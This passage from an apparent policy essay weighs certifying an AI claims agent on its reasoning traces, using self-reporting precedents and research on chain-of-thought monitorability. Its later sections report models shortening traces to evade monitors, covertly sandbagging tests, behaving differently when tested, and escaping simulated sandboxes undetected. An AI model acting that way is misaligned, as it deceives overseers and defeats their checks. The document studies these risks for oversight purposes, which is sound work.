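If faking a point costs only €25,000, a company with a true score of 65 can reach even a pass mark of 100 for €875,000, less than the €1 million a certificate is worth to it. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best test gives that company a one-in-eight chance of a certificate without faking. That chance is worth €125,000, the same amount the company would have left after faking its way to 100, so it has no reason to lie. A regulator would find it hard to defend a lottery that certifies some insurers known to discriminate.

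If faking takes no effort, the certifier learns nothing from the test and has to approve or reject everyone based on what it believed beforehand. Traces are closer to this case than to the others, since an applicant can change the wording of 3,000 of them with one sentence. Reducing the number of suspicious traces allowed from three to zero would do little to stop such an applicant.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification helps most when faking takes little effort or money, and that only detection helps when it takes none. If the certifier can see how much an applicant has faked, it can give the evidence less weight accordingly. The insurer's certifier could ask for every version of the agent's instructions and discount traces written after someone told the agent to avoid certain words.

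### Making it cheaper to admit a breach

None of this gives the owner of Agent A a reason to submit a trace that admits discrimination. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how large that reason would have to be. If an authority catches a share p of violators and fines them s, a violator expects to pay ps by staying silent. It will report itself if the penalty for doing so, r, is no higher:

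r ≤ ps.

If the fine is €1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, then r, the fine for violators who report themselves, can be at most €100,000, a 90% discount. The discount does not make violations more attractive, because the violator expects to pay the same either way. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who have reported.

The discount has to be larger if investigators miss some breaches. If the certifier examines one insurer in ten and its reader catches 40% of breaches, the insurer's chance of being caught is 4%, and it should pay no more than €40,000 if it admits the breach.

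A certificate complicates this, because losing it is also a penalty. Suppose a certificate is worth €1 million a year, and an insurer caught hiding a breach loses that sum as well as paying the €1 million fine. Silence then costs the insurer €80,000 on average. If it reports the breach and loses its certificate for two months while it repairs the agent, it loses about €167,000, so it will keep quiet even if the authority waives the whole fine. The certifier cannot leave the certificate unchanged for an agent it knows is breaking the rule, but it could let the insurer keep the certificate for unaffected claims and have staff decide the others until the repair is done. That might cost the insurer less than €80,000.

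Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people often fail to report their own breaches: the discount is too small, they think detection is unlikely, or they do not know they have broken the rule. The third is the hardest problem for AI systems. The owner of Agent A can find its breaches by reading the traces, but Agent B's traces seldom reveal any, so its owner may not know of breaches to report, however large the discount. A discount alone could even encourage insurers not to look. The certifier would have to combine it with a duty to search for breaches, and refuse to treat an agent as compliant merely because its owner had found none in traces like Agent B's.

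## What happened when regulators relied on self-reported data

Regulators have judged factories, city governments and banks on figures those organisations supplied themselves, and researchers have sometimes been able to check the figures against a second measurement. In the cases below, the figures mostly erred in favour of whoever supplied them, and several studies found the largest errors where an unfavourable figure would have hurt the supplier most. Some reforms reduced the errors, and one also made factories pollute less.

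| Case | Who produced the figures | What a good figure earned | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat, India | Auditors whom each factory chose and paid | No fine or closure | Repeat measurements at the same outlets |
| Air quality in Chinese cities | City environmental bureaus, later private contractors | Better promotion prospects for city leaders | Readings after automation, satellite data |
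| Air quality in US counties | Monitoring stations, many on a published timetable | Lighter regulation of local industry | Satellite data for the days in between |
| Toxic emissions from US plants | The plants themselves | Mainly a better reputation | Government pollution monitors |
| Credit risk at German banks | The banks' own models | A lower capital requirement | Actual defaults, estimates without money at stake |
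| Trading risk at large banks | The banks' own models | A lower capital requirement | Later trading losses |

Economists tend to study a self-reporting scheme when they suspect manipulation and can find something to check the reports against, so these cases are not a random sample, and honest schemes may be underrepresented. Schemes that nobody can check do not appear in the literature.

### Paid auditors in Gujarat

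Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the factories in the study below, a private audit firm visits in three seasons a year, samples the waste water and the air from the boiler stack, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams need recertification every two years, a firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its licence.

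Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

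Together with the regulator, they put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under a different system for two years.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, meaning independent repeat measurements, of a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
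4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for airborne dust, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, 59% of readings were above the limit and only 19% were in that range. An auditor who invents a figure has a reason to choose that range, because a very low reading might look suspicious.

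The pattern held for other pollutants in air and water. The figures below combine all of them.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of the auditors' "within the limit" readings that hid a breach | 34% | 8% |

If the back-checks are right and no auditor reported a compliant reading as a breach, the last row follows from the other two, and about a third of the favourable readings under the old system were false. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

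About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system, mainly because they discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it took such measures more than 70% of the time for readings above ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

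Every factory in the new system got all the changes, so Duflo and colleagues can't say exactly which one worked. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They also argue that the changes work only in combination. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. But two years is a short time, and they warn that back-check staff might eventually collude with the auditors.

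If the insurer chooses and pays its certifier, it has the same power over the certifier that the factories had over their auditors.

### Two attempts to get honest readings in China

Chinese city leaders wanted low pollution readings because the central government considered environmental targets when promoting officials. The cities' environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the capital, where nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or send a lower number. In 2008, the US embassy in Beijing started publishing hourly readings from its own monitor. They were typically higher than the official ones, and people began to doubt the official figures.

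The government's first remedy was to have monitoring stations send their readings to the central authorities automatically and in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and after each station's city made the switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, and the cities kept the same instruments and method for PM10. The rise therefore very likely came from more accurate reporting rather than dirtier air.

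A city could have disguised its earlier underreporting by switching at a time of year when pollution normally falls, so Greenstone and colleagues also looked separately at the cities that switched on the government's deadline. These cities had probably not chosen the date for that purpose. Of the 74 cities they could assess individually, 33 had clearly underreported. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, which suggests that the false readings had led people to protect themselves too little. The government was also publicising the dangers of air pollution at the time, so the new readings may not explain the whole increase.

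Officials still found ways to distort readings from automated stations. Some had water sprayed near the stations, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government took control of the stations from the cities and paid six private firms to run them. Each firm ran stations in several provinces, which was supposed to prevent close ties with local officials.

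The cities also influenced the readings by awarding public contracts to the firms that ran their monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) shows that the chance of a city awarding such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not, and the city took fewer measures against air polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed them.

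Paying auditors from a central pool, as in Gujarat, is of limited use if they can earn more from the same client in another way. A certifier that also sells advice to insurers would have this problem even if someone else paid for the audit.

### Good behaviour on the days that count

A record can also mislead when every measurement in it is accurate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties keep airborne particles below national limits. Many stations measure only every sixth day to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates for the coming year. If a county breaks the limits, its factories face stricter permits and inspections, and the county may lose federal money for roads.

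Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five days between them. Particle pollution near these stations was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the limit, and almost vanished when its air had been good. Stations that measured every day showed no gap, and where a station closed, the gap disappeared. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a gap that follows the six-day monitoring schedule so closely.

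Local governments seem to have played a part. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and avoid other pollution. The warnings were lawful and probably did some good, but they also made the county look cleaner to the EPA than it was on average. An insurer might similarly make the agent look better by having its most experienced staff supervise it during an audit.

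Daily measurement would remove the opportunity to pollute more on unmeasured days. By the EPA's 1993 figures, it costs about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for measurement every sixth day, so switching the roughly 600 stations would cost an extra $12 million a year. At the current pace, Zou doesn't expect the network for the finest particles to be fully continuous until 2035. The equivalent for an AI system would be reading every reasoning trace, which is feasible with an AI reader but doesn't help if the traces leave out the reason for the system's behavior.

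Some air monitors also seem to have stopped working when high pollution readings were likely. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, compared shutdowns with days on which local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took samples 33% less often on those days. In a test of more than 1,300 monitors, the paper found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A single gap proves little, because instruments break down for many reasons, but breakdowns should not be more common on days when smog is forecast.

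A certifier can apply the same test to traces the insurer cannot produce. If 30 of 3,000 traces are missing and the agent refuses 10% of claims, about three of the missing traces should belong to refusals. If 20 of them do, the insurer needs to explain why so many do, even if its logging software really did fail.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a more extreme example. Their software controlled emissions more tightly during official tests than in normal driving, so even honest testers with accurate instruments got misleading results. An AI agent could also behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to, because some models can recognize from their input that they are probably being tested.

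### Plants that report their own toxic emissions

American plants must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database. The programme does not limit those releases, so a low figure mainly helps a company's reputation.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' self-reported emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors. When reported emissions fell sharply, the monitors did not always record similar drops. This is weaker evidence than an independent measurement at a factory's own chimney, because a monitor picks up pollution from many sources and the wind affects what reaches it. A mismatch therefore casts doubt on the reports in general but can't identify which plant misreported.

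They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many collections of figures that range over several orders of magnitude, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

a regularity known as Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. If the monitors' readings for a chemical followed a declining pattern of this kind, the plants' reports should have followed a similar one. The test is useful because it needs no second measurement of each plant. But an honest engineer who rounds every estimate to 500 or 1,000 pounds would also disturb the pattern, so a failed test is a reason to look more closely and does not prove fraud.

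The EPA checks some reports by calling the plants. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, many calls go to plants with the largest releases or the largest changes since the year before. A plant that reports the same false figure every year would probably attract less attention than one that corrects its figures.

Self-reported data can also make a company look worse than it is. EPA data seemed to show dangerous, cancer-causing emissions in Portland, but a ProPublica journalist investigated and found that this was not true. An AI system's trace could contain the same kind of error. It might list a claimant's nationality as a ground for refusing a claim that the agent would have refused anyway. A certifier that relied on the trace would then wrongly blame the agent for basing the refusal on nationality.

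### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

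The approvals took years, so for some time the same bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two such banks under different rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the coming year, but the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected the capital requirement.

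The banks seem to have known that their estimates were too low, since they charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that capital requirements for loans under the new rules would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if the banks had used actual default rates. The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital, as the theory of manipulable data predicts.

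When existing loans moved to the new rules, their estimates did not change significantly, but the models performed worse on loans that banks made after the reform. This suggests that staff did not go back and lower old estimates. The new incentive probably affected how they built the models, or what unfavourable information they put into them. Of these precedents, this is the closest to an AI developer that keeps whichever version of a model produces clean traces, because the figures can improve without anyone falsifying them.

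Banks also estimate their trading risk, using models that calculate a loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the model is accurate, the bank should exceed that loss about 0.63 times per quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly results from large American, Canadian and European banks for *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*.

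| Period | Losses above the bank's own estimate, per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Over the whole period, the models' loss estimates look slightly too high. But during the financial crisis, when accurate estimates were most needed, losses exceeded the estimates almost two and a half times as often as they should have.

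After a bank's capital had fallen by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more losses beyond its own estimates in the following quarter, after accounting for differences between banks and market conditions that quarter. Regulators treat a bank more strictly once it has more than four such losses in a year. A bank that has just crossed this line has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from underreporting than a bank just below the line. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many losses beyond their estimates in the next quarter as banks just below it. Bad luck and poor models could explain some of these losses, but there is no obvious reason for the quality of the models to change so abruptly at that point.

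Regulators tried to keep banks honest through backtesting, which compares a bank's risk estimates with its later losses. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate on no more than four days in a year keeps the lowest capital multiplier, 3, and the multiplier rises to 4 for a bank with ten or more such days. The test is not very sensitive. If a bank understates its risk so much that losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%, and the days are independent, it still has about a 43% chance of staying at four or fewer in a year of 252 trading days. Any penalty also comes later, so a bank that is short of capital may accept a possible cost next year in exchange for relief today. Begley and colleagues point out that such a system works worst in a crisis, when capital is hardest to raise.

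The next version of the rules, Basel III, kept the banks' models and added some corrections. In Germany, the mismatch between capital requirements and actual losses had been worse where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. This is an argument for limiting an applicant's choices even if the applicant keeps control of the model.

### Reports that the regulator may not punish

American aviation has had more success with self-reports by using them for a different purpose. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses, including their own, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, started its own reporting programme in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licence. The FAA therefore handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has run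 the system since 1976 with FAA funding.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database. The regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. If the regulator learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, provided the violation was not deliberate and other conditions are met. This goes further than the discount for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, because an honest report can itself protect the person who made it.

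Protected reports are good for discovering hazards. If several crews describe almost lining up with the wrong runway at the same airport, someone can check the lights and markings there without first proving each account. But the reports are poor evidence of how safe an airline is, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not corroborate what people write. An increase in reports may mean more mistakes or more candour, and a low number would not be a reason to certify an airline.

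An industry body could collect reasoning traces on terms similar to those for pilots' reports, remove the names and warn other insurers about recurring faults. If a certifier used the same traces to judge applicants, they would lose that protection. Pilots also usually know when they have made a mistake, while the owner of an AI agent often doesn't know when the agent has made one.

### How reasoning traces differ from emissions data

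A chimney emits dust whether or not anyone measures it, so a second team in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by repeating the measurement in the same place, with the same kind of instrument and in the same units, usually within a couple of weeks. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single back-check could disagree with an honest audit. Over hundreds of pairs, these differences should cancel out unless the auditors were skewing their figures.

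A certifier has no equally direct way to check why the agent refused a claim. It can run the agent on the same file again, but the same model writes the new trace too. If a hundred traces all cite the exclusion for flood damage, they show only that the agent cites it consistently. The traces could look the same if the agent had refused the claim because of the claimant's passport. Activations are closer to independent evidence, because the model does not compose them for a reader, but they are numbers that somebody has to interpret.

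This difference weakens the case for applying the Gujarat results to AI. Auditors there could expect a reliable check on a fifth of their readings and stood to lose money if the readings were wrong. An auditor rating the faithfulness of traces would have no comparable check, so a regulator could pay for agreement with a second reader but not for accuracy, and two readers can agree just because both found the same text plausible.

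The threat of a check also works differently on AI agents than on human auditors. An auditor who has not taken a sample knows the reported figure is invented, and stops inventing figures when back-checks begin. An insurer may sincerely believe its agent's traces, and the agent has no fee or licence to lose. Gema and colleagues found that telling models about monitoring did not reliably make them more open about what had influenced them. Penalties can still persuade the developer and the insurer to look for faults, but they are unlikely to make an existing model's account of its reasoning more truthful.

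On the other hand, a certifier can run an AI agent thousands of times on altered inputs, while researchers cannot replay a day in Gujarat with a different auditor. Behn and colleagues had to find companies that happened to have loans under both sets of rules, and Zou depended on an arbitrary calendar. A certifier can create its own comparison by swapping the nationality in each claim, as described earlier.

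Altering files also solves the problem of small groups. The earlier example had only 150 claimants of the nationality in question, too few to reveal a three-point difference in refusals, but a certifier can change the nationality on any claimant's file. If the true refusal rates are 10% and 13%, running about 1,800 claims once with each nationality gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. Comparing the two versions of each claim directly could raise that chance. The insurer's archive of 60,000 claims is more than large enough for this test.

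Such a test gives the certifier a second measurement of the decisions, which can contradict the traces. If the refusal rate stays the same after the swap, the certifier has good evidence that nationality doesn't affect it, but still doesn't know whether the traces are accurate about anything else, such as how much weight the agent gave to the loss adjuster's report.

Reruns also have weaknesses. An agent might recognize a long series of nearly identical claims as a test and behave better than it does at work, as Volkswagen's cars did. Reruns require the version of the agent that made the original decisions. An inspector who returns to a factory after a year will usually find the same chimney, but a developer may already have withdrawn the model, as METR found at OpenAI.

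## How long a certificate based on the record stays valid

A certificate for the claims agent covers the version that the certifier tested. The insurer will probably replace that version before long, because the provider may retire the underlying model or a newer one may settle claims faster. How much a model writes down, and how accurately, depends on its training, so both can change when the model is replaced, even if the instructions and kinds of claim stay the same.

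Suppose the certifier's reader flags 40% of the old version's breaches but only 10% of the new version's, because the new one mentions nationality less often. By the earlier calculation, the lowest breach rate that 3,000 clean traces can rule out then rises from 0.25% to 1%. To detect this change, the certifier has to test the new version on cases with known answers, because an agent that reveals less of its reasoning produces traces that look cleaner.

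### No-trace capability and trace controllability

Researchers track two quantities that help predict such a change. The first is no-trace capability, which is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Testers give the model problems of graded difficulty and make it answer immediately. They often express the result as the time a skilled person would need for the hardest problems the model can solve.

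Trace controllability is how far a model can shape its reasoning on instruction, for example by leaving out a certain word:

controllability = (traces that follow the instruction) / (all traces written under such an instruction).

Each quantity is relevant to one of the two claims in Schulz's safety case. A model with high no-trace capability may not need to write out the reasoning behind a harmful act. A model with high controllability may write the reasoning but leave out the part a monitor would flag. Both quantities measure what a model can do, so a high score does not show that the model hides anything in ordinary work.

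In March 2026 the evidence on whether models can control their reasoning traces was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words, writing only in lower case or adding a given word to every sentence. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. Many wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still did not follow it. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind 5% of the time.

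An insurer that told its agent never to mention nationality in its reasoning would therefore probably have had little success with the models of that time. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracked one small open model through its training in mathematics and found that its score fell by more than a factor of ten.

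OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low in more capable models. It described the test as an early warning and promised to publish the results for its future frontier models.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers who thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's own documentation, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Astra is hard to monitor*, supported them. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%.

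The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured Astra's no-trace capability before the release. According to Mowshowitz, the result was about 30 minutes, while the model's general ability would have suggested five to nine minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI also had little time and could not complete its tests of how well Astra evades monitors when it works as an agent.

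OpenAI also tested evasion. When Astra was attempting something bad and knew that a monitor was reading its trace, it shortened the trace disproportionately and sometimes escaped a monitor that saw only the trace. Monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably, according to Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers. Asking Astra to be harder to monitor made a difference, but asking it to be easier to monitor did not help. A certifier therefore could not repair the record by adding such a request to the agent's instructions.

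When asked to, Astra could also deliberately underperform on a test without a monitor noticing. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this if the model did it covertly. This makes measurements of no-trace capability less reliable, because a model that deliberately gave wrong answers when it had to answer immediately would seem to depend on its trace more than it does.

In a test with a more favourable result, researchers gave Astra a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside its main task. A monitor that saw both the trace and the actions, and looked for unrelated mathematics, detected the secret work every time. OpenAI inferred that Astra cannot hide reasoning it needs inside innocent text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

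Mowshowitz rejects the second inference, arguing that someone plotting a revolution can keep useful notes on train times in a notebook the secret police will read, as long as the plot never appears there. This objection also applies to the claims agent, and the medical study by Bürger and colleagues, described earlier, supports it.

OpenAI did not deny the decline. It told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company's chief scientist went further. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes:

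1. Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. As Constantin points out, the EU code makes such reporting a formal requirement for signatories. A signatory in OpenAI's position would have to use its Model Report to tell the AI Office about the decline if it materially affected the company's safeguards. The insurer would still depend on what the provider chose to publish.

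### Why newer models may need the trace less

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what affects the two quantities. It covers pretraining (in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models generated.

| What changed | Main effect reported |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Higher no-trace capability |
| Some changes of architecture | Higher no-trace capability |
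| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can raise controllability |

The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A plausible reason for the link with no-trace capability is that many texts skip steps. To predict what follows "47 × 23 =", a model has to do the multiplication inside its layers.

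Architecture can have a similar effect. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its calculation through the same layers several times before writing each token. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and four loops can run 240 layers in sequence between one token and the next, so it relies less on writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

Although OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, it concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers make them more intelligent. The findings on reinforcement learning show how quickly such evidence can become outdated. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no apparent damage from reinforcement learning at the scale the company then used. In March 2026, reinforcement learning seemed to reduce controllability,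 but in November OpenAI reported that it can increase controllability. The results may all be correct, since they come from different models and kinds of training. But a certifier relying on the March result would have expected Astra's training to make its traces harder to manipulate.

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence, not to its architecture or direct pressure on its traces. Mowshowitz accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but thinks the drop is too large for that to be the only cause. One other possible cause is recurrent depth. OpenAI disputed press reports that a new technique had made Astra's reasoning less transparent. According to Mowshowitz, the model does use a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes that this has done minimal damage so far. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) leaves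 open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Another possible cause is the training data, which may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor traces.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, tests the first suspicion against the trend. It finds that lower perplexity consistently goes with higher no-trace capability, and that changes of architecture can raise that capability further. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, on one benchmark GPT-6 Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models. OpenAI's own line includes Astra, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look normal.

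In the same summary, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is about 8 standard deviations above the trend on another benchmark. This suggests that the later version has not returned to the old pattern, so a certifier that tested an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol should not assume that its findings apply to an agent built on either Astra model. Because the benchmarks differ, the figure does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do more without a reasoning trace than its predecessor.

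A certifier could not easily repeat a developer's measurement of what a model can do without a reasoning trace. Public interfaces do not always let a customer turn reasoning off, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' capability without a trace varies with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. That would be useful to a certifier, but the figures would still be the developer's own.

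### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI had warned of this kind of decline before Astra came out. Its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken, affecting four sources of evidence: internal activations, reasoning traces, a system's actions, and the messages AI systems send one another. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques largely worked at that time, but they depended on properties that might not last, such as systems reasoning in text and having a limited ability to game tests. Developers did not routinely track many of these properties, so some losses could go unnoticed.

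Some of the routes would make a certificate hard even to define. Taylor describes future systems that might store memories as vectors, which people cannot read, or keep updating their weights between sessions. An agent whose weights changed every week would have no fixed version to certify.

AISI then tracked these properties in its pre-release tests of leading models, and Taylor and colleagues published the results on 2 December. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main measurements. Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Among models tested earlier, the highest figure was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

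If these results carry over to other work, they undermine the earlier expectation that the insurer's agent would need its trace for the arithmetic in a claim, because a claims handler can do that arithmetic in well under 40 minutes. But competition problems reward insight more than long arithmetic, so Astra may still need to write such sums down. The certifier would have to test this.

AISI also tested how well models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did better than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Their difficulty with long reasoning gives the insurer little reassurance, because the trace for a routine claim is short.

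In a third test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. 凤凰网 adds that AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The newest model in the study, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, scored 32%. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

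A certifier that switches from traces to action logs therefore cannot assume that the logs will stay useful either. Still, a claims agent with a few tools has far fewer ways to disguise what it does than a model trying to break out of a computer system. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Whether models will go on reasoning in text

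The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that write their reasoning out. If that happens, there will be no trace to read. Developers have commercial reasons, described earlier, to try models that don't write out their reasoning.

On the other side, Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the transformer's need to pass long chains of dependent steps through text. They concede that the text need not be understandable, since a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings. In practice, learning from human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words normally. The results for Astra partly support their argument, because Astra could not hide the mathematics it had to write down.

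Models might also keep writing out reasoning that is no longer useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks that if greater capability alone explains Astra's decline, monitoring by reading traces is unlikely to last another year unless someone improves it. Pachocki regards the problems as "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to combine traces with monitors that read a model's activations. Anwar and colleagues offer the most concrete grounds for optimism. Their training method improved the two models with damaged traces described earlier, as well as a third that had become less monitorable after training on synthetic documents. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose traces nobody had damaged.

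Much of this disagreement concerns long and difficult tasks, such as planning an attack on a company's servers. Traces may well stay informative on such tasks for some years, because a model has to keep track of so much. The insurer's certificate depends on a much simpler decision, for which the trace was weak evidence even in the models of 2025. Both quantities that OpenAI and AISI measure are changing in ways that make this evidence weaker.

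### What should void a certificate

A finding about past decisions does not expire. If the certifier has shown that the agent openly gave nationality as a reason in no more than 0.125% of last year's claims, that remains true even if the insurer later switches models. But permission to rely on the finding for future claims can lapse. Taylor recommends that developers forecast whether the properties behind their safety arguments will last, "so that safety arguments do not silently expire". A certificate can similarly name the events that would end it.

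A new version of the underlying model should suspend the certificate automatically, and so should a substantial rewrite of the agent's instructions, since these also affect what it writes. An insurer can keep using the certified version while the certifier tests the new one, provided the provider still offers it. Insurers could otherwise object that new versions arrive too often for automatic suspension, since OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra about three months after GPT-6 Astra. To test a new version, the certifier can run it on the same planted influences, measure how many are acknowledged in the traces, and restore the certificate if the results hold up.

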